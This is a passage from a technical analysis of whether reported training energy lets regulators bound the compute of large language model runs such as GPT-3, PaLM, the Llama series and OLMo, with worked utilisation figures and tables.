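Patterson and colleagues worked it out by dividing the FLOPs by the speed and by 10,000 GPUs, a number suggested by an NVIDIA press release. This gave 14.8 days. They point out that the number of GPUs makes no difference to the emissions, since ten times fewer GPUs would simply take ten times longer. The widely quoted 1,287 MWh is therefore

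3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (24.6 × 10^12) × 330 × 1.10 joules,

converted to megawatt-hours. Working backwards from it can only return the original FLOPs.

GPT-3 falls just outside the power-known range because its GPUs ran at 19.7% of their peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, slightly below the assumed minimum of 20%. A small change in the accounting would have put it inside the range. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* lists GPT-3 at 21%, a figure taken from Google's paper on its PaLM model. This figure may be higher because the PaLM paper's method also counts attention, the computation that relates tokens to each other. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the method's formula as 6*N* + 12*LHQT* FLOPs per token, where *N* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads, *Q* the size of each head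 and *T* the length of the text.

The miss still matters for choosing the range, because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive training runs of its time and falls below the range's minimum when accurate figures are used. Its average over the whole run was probably even lower, since the 14.8-day figure includes no time for crashes or restarts.

### Why rated power does not give a strict limit

A TPU v3's peak throughput of 123 trillion FLOPs per second, divided by its TDP of 450 watts, gives 273 billion FLOPs per joule. A regulator can't treat this as a firm upper limit on a run's efficiency, because a chip can draw less than its TDP. A run could therefore exceed the figure, even though no chip exceeds its peak throughput and the servers and network only add to the power.

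TDP is a worst case for the chip's power draw, and a chip can run a heavy workload without reaching it. The TPU v3 averaged 283 watts across the four runs, including power for the rest of the system. At peak throughput and 283 watts, it would perform 435 billion FLOPs per joule. Power would probably rise as the chip approached peak throughput, but it might not reach the 450-watt TDP.

A run exceeds the supposed limit whenever its utilisation is higher than its system power divided by TDP. That threshold is 63% at 283 watts and 54% at Switch Transformer's 245 watts. The only strict limit is actual accelerator-hours × peak throughput, and calculating it from energy requires the run's own average power.

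GPUs are less likely to break the limit. Patterson and colleagues explain that the V100 adjusts its speed and voltage as it runs, so its average power stays close to its TDP, while TPU v2 and v3 lack these features. A GPU can speed up when it has power to spare, and has to slow down when it reaches its power limit. *TPU v4* reports that the A100 averaged 1,280 MHz in one language-model benchmark because NVIDIA's software capped its power. The A100's peak throughput assumes 1,410 MHz, so even perfect utilisation would have reached only 91% of it.

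LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, came close to exceeding the limit. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that training ran on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5% utilisation, performing 3.55 × 10^23 FLOPs and using 451 MWh at a PUE of 1.10. The IT energy was therefore 410 MWh, or 1.48 × 10^12 joules. At 273 billion FLOPs per joule, that would allow 4.03 × 10^23 FLOPs, so LaMDA reached 88% of the limit, compared with 51% to 61% for the four earlier TPU v3 runs.

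The supposed limit is also the top of the chip-known range, because the top combines the range's lowest power, 0.6 times TDP, with its highest utilisation, 60%, and the two factors cancel. A run that exceeds the limit therefore also fails the chip-known test.

However, LaMDA's energy figure is imputed. Thoppilan and colleagues describe the system power as measured, but they took the 289-watt figure from Meena, which ran at a much lower utilisation. LaMDA probably drew more power than Meena, which would put it further from the limit. It would have broken the limit if it drew less than 254 watts, which is possible given that Switch Transformer drew 245 watts.

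The energy figure also fails to settle a disagreement about LaMDA's compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the same model at 5.54 × 10^23 FLOPs, based on 674 billion training tokens, which is 56% more than the LaMDA paper's total. This is above both the chip-known range and the power-known range, the latter of which ends at 3.8 × 10^23. Doing that much computation in the chip-hours given in the LaMDA paper would require 88% utilisation, far more than any other run here achieved. Either the token count or the chip-hours must be wrong, or they describe different runs. A regulator would want to find this kind of inconsistency, but could do so by comparing tokens with chip-hours, without the energy figure.

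### GLaM and PaLM

Two later Google models, both trained on TPU v4 chips, provide a better test because their system power was measured and their FLOPs can be calculated from parameter and token counts. The TPU v4's peak is about 275 trillion FLOP/s, since the A100's peak of 312 trillion is 1.13 times as high.

GLaM is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion are active for each token. In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) report a measured system power of 326 watts and a PUE of 1.11. They report that training used 213 MWh for the first 280 billion tokens and 456 MWh for the full 600 billion. The second figure is almost exactly the first scaled by the number of tokens, so they may have calculated it that way.

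GLaM's complete training run used 6 × 96.6 × 10^9 × 600 × 10^9 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOPs. This falls within the range estimated from known power, 2.5 × 10^23 to 7.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, and corresponds to a utilisation of 28%.

Two mistakes are easy to make here. Counting all 1.2 trillion parameters gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than three times the ceiling. Comparing the 213 MWh with all 600 billion tokens gives an apparent utilisation of 60%, which is just inside the range, so the test wouldn't detect this mistake.

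PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was by far the largest of these runs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists it at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, a quarter of the European threshold. Wang, Roberts and colleagues, who used the same data center, report in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) that PaLM ran for 1,200 hours on 6,144 chips and for 336 hours on 3,072 chips, a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, quotes the PaLM paper's measured system power of 378.5 watts per chip. Multiplying this by the chip-hours gives an IT energy of about 3,180 MWh.

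The power-known range is 1.7 × 10^24 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOPs, and PaLM's disclosed total is inside it. The implied utilisation of 30% is surprisingly low, because Google reported much higher figures:

| Measure of PaLM's utilisation | Value | FLOPs it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware FLOPs, while training | 57.8% | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Model FLOPs, while training | 46% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Model FLOPs over all chip-hours | 30% | 2.5 × 10^24 |

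*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reported hardware FLOPs utilization of 57.8%, which counts repeated operations. Google later reported model FLOPs utilization of 46%, which excludes them, so recomputation made up about a fifth of the operations the chips executed.

Utilisation drops from 46% to 30% because the run used more chip-hours than the higher figure implies. At 46% utilisation, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs would have taken about 5.5 million chip-hours, but PaLM used 8.4 million, so the reported utilisation doesn't account for about a third of them. According to the passage quoted in *Astronomia ex machina*, the hours include "some downtime and repeated steps". The 46% also describes training on 6,144 chips, and the stage with half as many may have run at a different utilisation.

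BLOOM lost only about 10% of its time. A regulator who treated PaLM's 46% utilisation as the average for the whole run would have overestimated PaLM's compute by half. If GPT-3 had lost as much time as PaLM, its average utilisation would have been about 13% instead of 19.7%.

As with BLOOM, these results show only that the chip-hours fit the models' size and data. Swapping the two models' power figures makes the energy affect the result. PaLM's energy with GLaM's 326 watts gives 1.9 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOPs, and GLaM's energy with PaLM's 378.5 watts gives 2.2 × 10^23 to 6.4 × 10^23. Both disclosed totals fall within these ranges, although the energy figures are still average power multiplied by time, not meter readings.

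The two models were also close in efficiency, at 235 billion FLOPs per joule for GLaM and 218 billion for PaLM. Multiplying PaLM's energy by GLaM's efficiency would have estimated PaLM's compute to within 8%. The same method underestimates LaMDA's compute. Applying the efficiencies of the four earlier TPU v3 runs to LaMDA's energy gives 2.1 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, compared with the 3.55 × 10^23 reported in its paper. LaMDA ran on the same type of chip, but at a much higher utilisation.

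### Gemma's metered energy appears only as emissions

Google's energy data for Gemma, a family of small open models it released in 2024, is closer to a meter reading than anything available for the earlier models. *Gemma* (2024) estimates pretraining emissions at about 131 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, based on hourly energy use reported by the company's TPU data centers. But the passage on emissions gives neither the energy in megawatt-hours nor the total FLOPs.

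Google trained the model called 2B on 3 trillion tokens and the one called 7B on 6 trillion. If the names are the parameter counts, the two runs together took an estimated 2.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

The energy is much harder to recover because Google matched each hour's electricity with the carbon intensity of the data center that used it. In the data that Patterson and colleagues collected for 2019 and 2020, Google's net carbon intensity ranged from 0.080 kg per kWh in Iowa to 0.545 in Taiwan. At those rates, 131 tonnes could correspond to anywhere from 240 to 1,640 MWh. The range already spans a factor of 3 when power is known, so this additional factor of nearly 7 would make the top of the combined range about 20 times the bottom.

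Even that may be too narrow. Google increased the figure to include the energy used to create and maintain the data center. It described the result as the total for its "training experiments", which could include more than the final runs.

Other emissions figures contain no new energy data. Wang and colleagues, for example, estimated 23.8 tonnes for their own experiments by scaling PaLM's 240.5 tonnes in proportion to chip-hours.

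### How far outside estimates missed

People without access to a developer's records have often estimated emissions with online calculators. Patterson and colleagues compared the results of two calculators with their own emissions figures, choosing the closest available location for each run. The ML Emissions Calculator's results were 0.53 to 1.64 times theirs, and Green Algorithms' results were 0.91 to 2.42 times theirs.

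These ratios cover emissions, so they combine errors in power, PUE and the carbon intensity of the electricity. Only the first two affect energy. The ML Emissions Calculator had already adopted Google's power readings for TPU v2 and v3, so its errors for those chips probably came mostly from PUE and carbon intensity. It showed users only the final emissions, so these errors can't be separated. The energy errors could have been smaller than the ratios suggest, or larger if a wrong carbon intensity offset them.

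The best-known mistake was much bigger. In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum of the University of Massachusetts estimated 284 tonnes of emissions from the neural architecture search (an automated search for better model designs) that Google had used to develop the Evolved Transformer. Patterson's team, which included the researchers behind the search, later put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

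Nearly all of this was an error in energy. The 2019 study's inputs imply about 655 MWh, compared with Google's figure of 7.5 MWh, a factor of 87. The two carbon intensities, 0.423 and 0.431 kg per kWh, were almost the same. The energy error had three parts:

- **The amount of computing, 18.7 times too high.** The search tested designs on a smaller model, with an eighth as much text in each training step. The 2019 study assumed full-size training throughout.
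- **The hardware, about 3.3 times.** The study assumed NVIDIA P100 GPUs, but Google had used TPU v2 chips, which did the same work with less energy.
- **The data center, about 1.4 times.** The study used the US average PUE of 1.58 instead of Google's 1.10.

The study's power figure was probably too low, which offset part of the error. It assumed 189 watts per P100, while Google's measurements of whole P100 systems averaged 271 watts. With the measured figure, the estimate would have been more than 40% higher still.

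Some later papers made the further mistake of treating the emissions from the whole search as those from training one model. Patterson and colleagues calculated in 2022 that training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer emitted 2.4 kg, so these papers overstated its emissions by a factor of about 120,000.

The largest part of the original error, the factor of 18.7, came from misunderstanding how much computing the search involved. An energy check could have caught this mistake because it starts from the electricity used. The search used 7.5 MWh at 208 watts per TPU v2, and the chip's peak is 46 trillion FLOP/s, so the search could have performed at most 5.4 × 10^21 FLOPs. Google's total of 2.91 × 10^21 implies 54% utilisation. A total 18.7 times as high would have been ten times the maximum.

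## Meta's OPT and Llama models: GPU-hours multiplied by rated power

Google measured the power its chips drew, whereas Meta estimates energy or emissions by multiplying GPU-hours by the GPU's rated power. Meta has published GPU-hours for each generation of Llama, its series of openly released language models. These runs can therefore be used to check whether Meta's GPU-hours fit its models' size and data at a plausible utilisation, but not whether a metered energy figure would have led to the right FLOPs.

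A dagger in the table marks a figure calculated from published ones. Utilisation is relative to 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, which Meta used up to and including Llama 2, and 989 trillion for the H100, which it used afterwards.

| Model | GPU-hours | Stated power; PUE | Energy or emissions | Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs | Utilisation† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 809,472 (assumed) | 400 W; 1.1 | 356 MWh | 175B | 300B | 3.15 × 10^23† | 35% |
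| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 82,432 | 400 W; 1.1 | 36 MWh | 6.7B | 1.0T | 4.0 × 10^22† | 43% |
| LLaMA 13B (2023) | 135,168 | 400 W; 1.1 | 59 MWh | 13.0B | 1.0T | 7.8 × 10^22† | 51% |
| LLaMA 33B (2023) | 530,432 | 400 W; 1.1 | 233 MWh | 32.5B | 1.4T | 2.7 × 10^23† | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 1,022,362 | 400 W; 1.1 | 449 MWh | 65.2B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10^23† | 48% |
| Llama 2 34B (2023) | 1,038,336 | 350 W; 1.1† | 154 t | 34B | 1.8T | 3.7 × 10^23† | 31% |
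| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 1,720,320† | 400 W†; 1.1† | 291 t† | 70B | 1.8T | 7.6 × 10^23† | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1.46M | 700 W; none given | 420 t | 8B | 15T+ | 7.2 × 10^23† | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 7.0M | 700 W; none given | 2,040 t | 70B | 15T+ | 6.3 × 10^24† | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.84M | 700 W; none given | 8,930 t | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 5.0M | 700 W; none given | 1,354 t | 17B active | 40T | 4.1 × 10^24† | 23% |
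| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 2.38M | 700 W; none given | 645 t | 17B active | 22T | 2.2 × 10^24† | 26% |

Llama 4 is still the newest generation on Meta's *Llama 4* page. The figure of 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If Llama 2 was instead trained on 2 trillion tokens, as is often reported, the 70B version's utilisation would be 43%.

With energy imputed this way, containment depends only on utilisation, and every run in the table passes except Llama 3.1 8B.

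### What the formula adds to the GPU-hours

*LLaMA*, the paper on the first generation, gives the formula:

**energy = GPU-hours × GPU power × PUE**

"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" uses the A100's TDP of 400 watts and a PUE of 1.1, so each GPU-hour counts as 0.44 kWh. The 65B model's 1,022,362 GPU-hours therefore come to 449 MWh. Dividing that total by 0.44 kWh only recovers the GPU-hours.

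The energy estimate depends on the power assumed for each GPU. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open 65-billion-parameter model, uses Meta's formula with 340 watts per GPU, because each of the project's A100s consistently drew about that much. At 340 watts, the estimate for LLaMA 65B would drop from 449 to 382 MWh. The K2 figure also supports the suspicion that BLOOM's GPUs drew somewhat less than their rated power on average.

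Meta's formula omits the power drawn by the processors, memory and network around the GPUs. If LLaMA 65B's servers drew 521 watts per GPU, as BLOOM's did, the run used about 530 MWh before any further allowance for cooling, compared with 409 MWh in Meta's calculation before PUE.

Even the GPU-hours may not be a record of time spent. Meta reports that its code processed about 380 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 1.4 trillion tokens take 1,023,000 GPU-hours, within 0.1% of the published number. Either the run lost almost no time, or Meta calculated the hours from the speed. The second seems more likely, since BLOOM lost about 10% of its time. In that case the 48% in the table is utilisation while training, and the average over the whole run was lower. (*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* gets 49.5% from the same speed, presumably because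 it also counts attention.)

Meta also estimates that developing all four models took 2,638 MWh, based on 2,048 GPUs running for about five months. But its formula gives roughly 3,200 MWh for five months, and 2,638 MWh corresponds to four months. The four final runs total only 777 MWh. If a regulator attributed all 2,638 MWh to those runs, their combined 9.4 × 10^23 FLOPs would imply 14% utilisation, and correct declarations would fall below the power-known range.

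### Why Meta's figures for OPT and BLOOM are higher

To compare its models with others, Meta applied the same formula to OPT and BLOOM and got 356 MWh for OPT and 475 MWh for BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues' paper on BLOOM lists 324 and 433 MWh. Both pairs of estimates use nearly the same GPU-hours and the same 400 watts per GPU, but Meta's are higher because it also multiplied by a PUE of 1.1.

For BLOOM, Meta lists 1,082,880 GPU-hours, which is exactly 384 GPUs for 117.5 days and 110 hours fewer than BigScience recorded. Meta's PUE of 1.1 isn't a measurement either, since the PUE of Jean Zay, where BLOOM was trained, was 1.2. The figures of 433 and 475 MWh come from the same multiplication, without and with an allowance for cooling, though an outsider might take them for two separate estimates that roughly agree.

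For OPT, Meta assumed 34 days on 992 GPUs and pointed to the project's logs. The run took much longer than that.

### OPT-175B: from 147 trillion FLOP/s to about 60

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and trained it on A100s at the end of 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report a speed of up to 147 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 47% of peak. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so training compute is

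6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs.

The dataset held only about 180 billion tokens, so the model saw much of the text more than once. Using 180 billion in the formula would make the count 40% too low.

Meta's own total is higher, at 4.30 × 10^23 FLOPs, according to the web page *OPT-175B*, which draws on the logbook that Meta's engineers kept during the run. Recomputation explains the difference, because it raises the FLOPs per parameter per token from 6 to 8. That brings the count to 4.2 × 10^23, and attention adds about 0.1 × 10^23. The training-time formula of Megatron-LM, the NVIDIA software that OPT's developers built on, also uses 8. So 4.30 × 10^23 is a count of hardware FLOPs, and the 147 trillion FLOP/s is almost certainly a hardware figure too. In model FLOPs, which exclude recomputation, each GPU reached about 108 trillion FLOP/s.

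The larger loss was time. At 147 trillion FLOP/s, 992 GPUs would need

4.30 × 10^23 ÷ (147 × 10^12 × 992) ≈ 2.95 million seconds,

or 34 days. This matches the 34 days in Meta's energy calculation, so OPT's GPU-hours appear to be FLOPs divided by the best reported speed. As with GPT-3, converting the energy back can only return the FLOPs that went in. The logbook runs from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, and Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has given the training time as 56 days. The same web page estimates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of the time.

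| OPT-175B's speed per GPU | 10^12 FLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, in hardware FLOPs | 147 | 47% |
| Without recomputation | 108 | 35% |
| Averaged over 56 days | 66 | 21% |
| Averaged over 63 days | 58 | 19% |

The gap of 22 to 29 days came partly from idle time and wasted work, and partly from GPUs running below their top speed of 147 trillion FLOP per second before a mid-run software update. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. During a manual restart, training stopped while engineers ran diagnostic tests, and the GPUs then had to repeat everything since the last saved checkpoint. The team also went back to earlier checkpoints when the training loss diverged (the model's errors suddenly grew), and it tried a different optimisation method midway but abandoned it.

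The lost days can't be split precisely between these causes, but the split matters for an energy check because idle GPUs draw much less power than busy ones. Each of BLOOM's A100s, with its share of the rest of the system, drew about 237 watts when idle and 521 watts in training. A meter would have recorded roughly 550 to 590 MWh if OPT's GPUs had been idle for all of the lost time, or 700 to 780 MWh if they had spent it on repeated work. Both are far above the 324 MWh from the 34-day calculation.

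Converted at 521 watts, these hypothetical readings imply a utilisation of 19% to 27%. OPT would probably have passed, but a correct declaration could have fallen just below the range.

Repeated work can add substantially to emissions in other projects too. *LLM360 K2* reports 49.8 tonnes of emissions for overheads from loss spikes, on top of 165.9 tonnes for pretraining, an increase of 30%.

Zhang and colleagues put OPT's emissions at 75 tonnes. Le Scao and colleagues give 231 grams per kWh for OPT's electricity, which implies 325 MWh, so the estimate seems to be based on the same 34 days. According to a footnote, including downtime, baselines and experiments would roughly double the total. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) presents the 75 tonnes as one seventh of GPT-3's footprint and attributes the reduction to energy efficiency. The published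 energy figures differ by a factor of only 4, and the rest of the gap in emissions comes from cleaner electricity. An outsider who used the emissions ratio to estimate OPT's energy would therefore have underestimated it by 40%.

### Llama 2 and the change to emissions

Meta stopped listing energy after the first generation of Llama. *Llama 2* (2023) gives GPU-hours, power and emissions. It lists power as 350 watts for the 34B model and 400 for the others. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a question on the Hugging Face website, mrchrisadams quotes the explanation that one of Meta's two clusters capped each GPU at 350 watts. According to the quoted passage, actual power varies with utilisation, and the calculation leaves out the network, the rest of the server and cooling.

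Meta's reported emissions suggest that it allowed for cooling. For the 7B model, 184,320 GPU-hours at 400 watts is 73.7 MWh, and Meta reports emissions of 31.22 tonnes, or 0.4234 kg per kWh. That is almost exactly the 0.385 kg per kWh from the first Llama paper multiplied by a PUE of 1.1.

For Llama 3.1, the same user found that Meta's link to its methodology led to a paper about Google's carbon footprint. Meta's model card describes power as the peak capacity per GPU, "adjusted for power usage efficiency", yet lists 700 watts, the H100's unadjusted TDP. The reported emissions work out to about 0.414 kg per kWh of GPU energy for Llama 3.1 and 0.387 for Llama 4. Meta doesn't state the PUE or carbon intensity, so readers can't tell which of the two changed.

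### Llama 3.1 405B: 30.84 million GPU-hours

The 405B model is the largest run in the table and the only one above the European threshold. Its 30.84 million GPU-hours at 700 watts come to 21.6 GWh for the GPUs alone. Dividing by 700 watts returns 30.84 million GPU-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, and the ceiling is

1.11 × 10^11 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.10 × 10^26 FLOPs.

The power-known range is 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOPs. The chip-known range, with system power between 420 and 1,120 watts, is 1.4 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26.

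Meta's published total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs matches 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion. Attention is enough to explain why Erben and colleagues' detailed count is higher, at 4.06 × 10^25. The model has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, and it mostly read text in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Under the formula that Google used for PaLM, attention would add 0.32 × 10^25, for a total of 4.1 × 10^25. (In a late stage Meta trained on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, where attention takes more computation than everything else, but that stage covered only about 800 billion tokens.)

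Both counts fall inside both ranges. They imply utilisations of 34.6% and 37.0%, so the choice of count makes little difference compared with the width of the ranges.

Meta also published enough to check the utilisation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 38% to 43% in BF16, a 16-bit format, with 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in the main configuration of 16,384 GPUs. At that speed, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOPs would take 28.2 million GPU-hours, 91% of the total on the model card. This agrees closely with the paper's separate report that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Unlike BLOOM and OPT, the 405B model needs no correction for recomputation, because Meta had enough memory to avoid it at the normal sequence length.

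The lost time is also more than the 1% that Erben and colleagues cite for Llama 3, but that estimate covers only hardware failures. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, including planned maintenance and software bugs.

If these GPU-hours are right, the legal question can be answered without any electricity data, because even the lowest compute estimate in the range for a known chip is above 10^25 FLOPs.

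Metered energy would probably have been higher than GPU-hours multiplied by rated power. At the power that Newkirk and colleagues' H100 servers drew in language-model training, the run would have used 23 to 30 GWh of IT energy. An outsider who converted 30 GWh at 700 watts per GPU would get a power-known range of 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. Both counts would still fall within the range, but much closer to the bottom.

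### Llama 3.1 8B falls below the range

The smallest Llama 3.1 model used 1.46 million GPU-hours, enough for 5.2 × 10^24 FLOPs at peak throughput. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 14% of that maximum. This is below the bottom of the power-known range, 1.0 × 10^24 FLOPs.

This is a clear miss, unlike GPT-3's narrow one. Attention accounts for a larger share of the compute in small models, but including it raises the utilisation only to about 18%, still below the 20% minimum. Perhaps Meta tuned its software mainly for the 405B model, or the GPU-hours include work beyond training on the 15 trillion tokens. There is no reason to think Meta under-reported anything, since it published the GPU-hours, model size and approximate token count that reveal the mismatch. A regulator applying the 20% minimum mechanically would still have flagged the model.

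### Llama 4: 16-bit or 8-bit?

Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters each. Using total parameters instead of active ones would give 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs for Scout, more than its GPUs could have performed at their 16-bit peak. The GPU-hours come from Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a copy of the model card, and the approximate token counts come from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

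The H100 can perform twice as many operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in a 16-bit one. All the ranges therefore double if Meta used FP8:

| Model | FLOPs | Power-known range, 16-bit | Utilisation | Power-known range, 8-bit | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | 3.6–11 × 10^24 | 23% | 7.1–21 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.7–5.1 × 10^24 | 26% | 3.4–10 × 10^24 | 13% |

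Both models pass with the 16-bit peak and fail with the 8-bit peak. The 8-bit peak also puts Scout just below the chip-known range and Maverick barely inside it.

The format is less of a problem for the earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that OPT kept its weights in a 16-bit format, and Meta's utilisation figures for Llama 3.1 405B are for BF16. The format used for Llama 4 is unclear. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that the company used FP8 for efficient training, but the only model it links to FP8 is Behemoth, a much larger one that was still in training at the time.

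Behemoth's GPUs reached 390 trillion FLOP/s each. That is 39% of the 16-bit peak, similar to Llama 3.1 405B, but only 19.7% of the 8-bit peak. The speed Meta advertised would therefore fall below the 20% minimum even before accounting for lost time. The 20% to 60% range comes from older models, and the minimum should be lower for 8-bit runs.

An outsider who doesn't know which format was used has to allow for both. Even with the power known, the estimate for Scout then ranges from 3.6 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, a factor of 6. The top of that range is well above the European threshold, although the model's calculated compute is less than half the threshold.

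Maverick also learned from Behemoth's outputs during training. For most of the data, Meta produced those outputs as part of Behemoth's own training, but it ran Behemoth separately on some new data. A forward pass through Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters takes about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, more than five times the compute needed to train Maverick on that token. A FLOP estimate based on Maverick's parameters and tokens omits these forward passes, while a meter on the cluster would include the energy they used.

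## OLMo: power sampled during training, on two kinds of hardware

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) measured power while training its OLMo language models and published the resulting energy use. It also publishes the models' sizes and token counts, so anyone can calculate their FLOPs without using GPU-hours. The energy and FLOP figures are therefore independent, unlike those for Meta's models, which makes them a real test of the conversion. The conversion works for the larger OLMo models, though most are near the bottom of the power-known range, and two small models fall below it.

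### One node, read every 25 milliseconds

For the first OLMo, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*) measured the power of a single node (one server with its GPUs) every 25 milliseconds, averaged the readings over the whole run and multiplied the average by the number of nodes. They then multiplied the result by a PUE of 1.1 to account for cooling.

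Only the first step is a measurement. The second assumes that every other node drew as much power as the sampled one. The team also assumed the PUE, choosing a value it considered typical of efficient data centers.

The readings also leave out part of the server. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for later OLMo models and describes its totals as a lower bound because they cover only the GPUs. The table in the 2024 paper likewise labels its figures as GPU power.

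That table lists 135 MWh for one training run and 104 MWh for another. The paper's text gives a total of 239 MWh, which is the sum before multiplying by the PUE. With the PUE, the total would be 263 MWh.

### The same model on AMD and NVIDIA chips

Ai2 trained its first 7B model twice, to check that its code worked on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. One run used up to 256 nodes of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, each with four AMD MI250X GPUs. The other used 27 nodes in Australia, each with eight NVIDIA A100s.

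The two runs didn't cover the same amount of text. The A100 model, which Ai2 calls the "twin", stopped at 2 trillion tokens, while the main model continued to 2.46 trillion. The dimensions in the paper imply about 6.9 billion parameters, which gives:

| | MI250X | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU energy | 135 MWh | 104 MWh |
| Tokens | 2.46 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOPs | 1.02 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^22 |
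| Energy per trillion tokens | 55 MWh | 52 MWh |
| FLOPs per joule of GPU energy | 209 billion | 221 billion |

The MI250X run used 30% more energy than the A100 run, mostly because it trained on more tokens. Per FLOP, the A100 was only about 6% more efficient, assuming the 135 MWh covers all 2.46 trillion tokens of the MI250X run. If the readings stopped at 2 trillion, the A100 would be 30% more efficient.

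The developer's software and setup may affect FLOPs per joule more than the make of chip does. Groeneveld's team lists 33 MWh for Meta's LLaMA 7B, which works out to about 340 billion FLOPs per joule, 50% more than OLMo achieved on the same type of GPU. Meta's energy figure assumes the GPUs drew their rated power, so the real gap was probably larger.

### What goes wrong if an estimator assumes the wrong chip

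Confusing the MI250X with the A100 would shift the chip-known range by only about 2%, because that range depends only on the energy and the chip's rated FLOPs per joule. AMD rates the MI250X at 383 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format and 500 watts, or 766 billion FLOPs per joule. The A100's ratings work out to 780 billion.

An outsider is more likely to miscount the AMD chips. Each MI250X contains two dies that software treats as separate GPUs, and Ai2 sometimes counts them that way. An outsider who combined the power of one die with the peak throughput of the whole module would double the estimate. The actual FLOP count for the LUMI run would then fall well below the power-known range.

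Mistaking the chips for a newer generation has nearly as large an effect. Suppose a regulator knew that the A100 run used 104 MWh but believed that Ai2 had used H100s. At 607 watts per GPU, which is about what Ai2's H100s drew, the power-known range would be 1.2 × 10^23 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOPs. The correct figure, 8.3 × 10^22, is below that range, so it would look like under-reporting.

The opposite error is more useful to a developer that wants to understate its compute, because claiming to have used A100s instead of H100s would lower the whole estimated range by 44%. A regulator therefore needs to verify the chip model as well as the energy use.

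### Eight runs, six inside the power-known range

Because Ai2's energy figures cover only GPUs, the conversion has to divide them by GPU power, without the rest of the system. For a fair test, that power should also come from somewhere other than the run itself:

- For the A100, 340 watts is the draw that the LLM360 project reported for its K2 model.
- For the MI250X, 400 watts comes from a later Ai2 project on Frontier, a US supercomputer, where each of the two dies averaged 200 watts.
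- For the H100, 607 watts comes from Ai2's experiments with 7B models before the final runs. Morrison and colleagues list 269,000 GPU-hours and 196 MWh for them, including a PUE of 1.2.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives the FLOP figures for the 1B model and OLMo 2. The other FLOP figures equal 6 × parameters × tokens. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters.

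| Run | GPU | GPU energy | FLOPs | Power-known range | Implied utilisation | Chip-known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (2024) | MI250X | 135 MWh | 1.02 × 10^23 | 0.93–2.8 × 10^23 | 22% | 0.47–3.7 × 10^23 |
| OLMo 7B twin (2024) | A100 | 104 MWh | 8.3 × 10^22 | 6.9–21 × 10^22 | 24% | 3.7–29 × 10^22 |
| OLMo 1B (2024) | H100 | 25 MWh | 2.2 × 10^22 | 2.9–8.8 × 10^22 | 15% | 1.6–13 × 10^22 |
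| OLMoE (2024) | H100 | 45 MWh | 3.0 × 10^22 | 5.3–16 × 10^22 | 11% | 2.9–23 × 10^22 |
| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | H100 | 131 MWh | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.5–4.6 × 10^23 | 23% | 0.83–6.7 × 10^23 |
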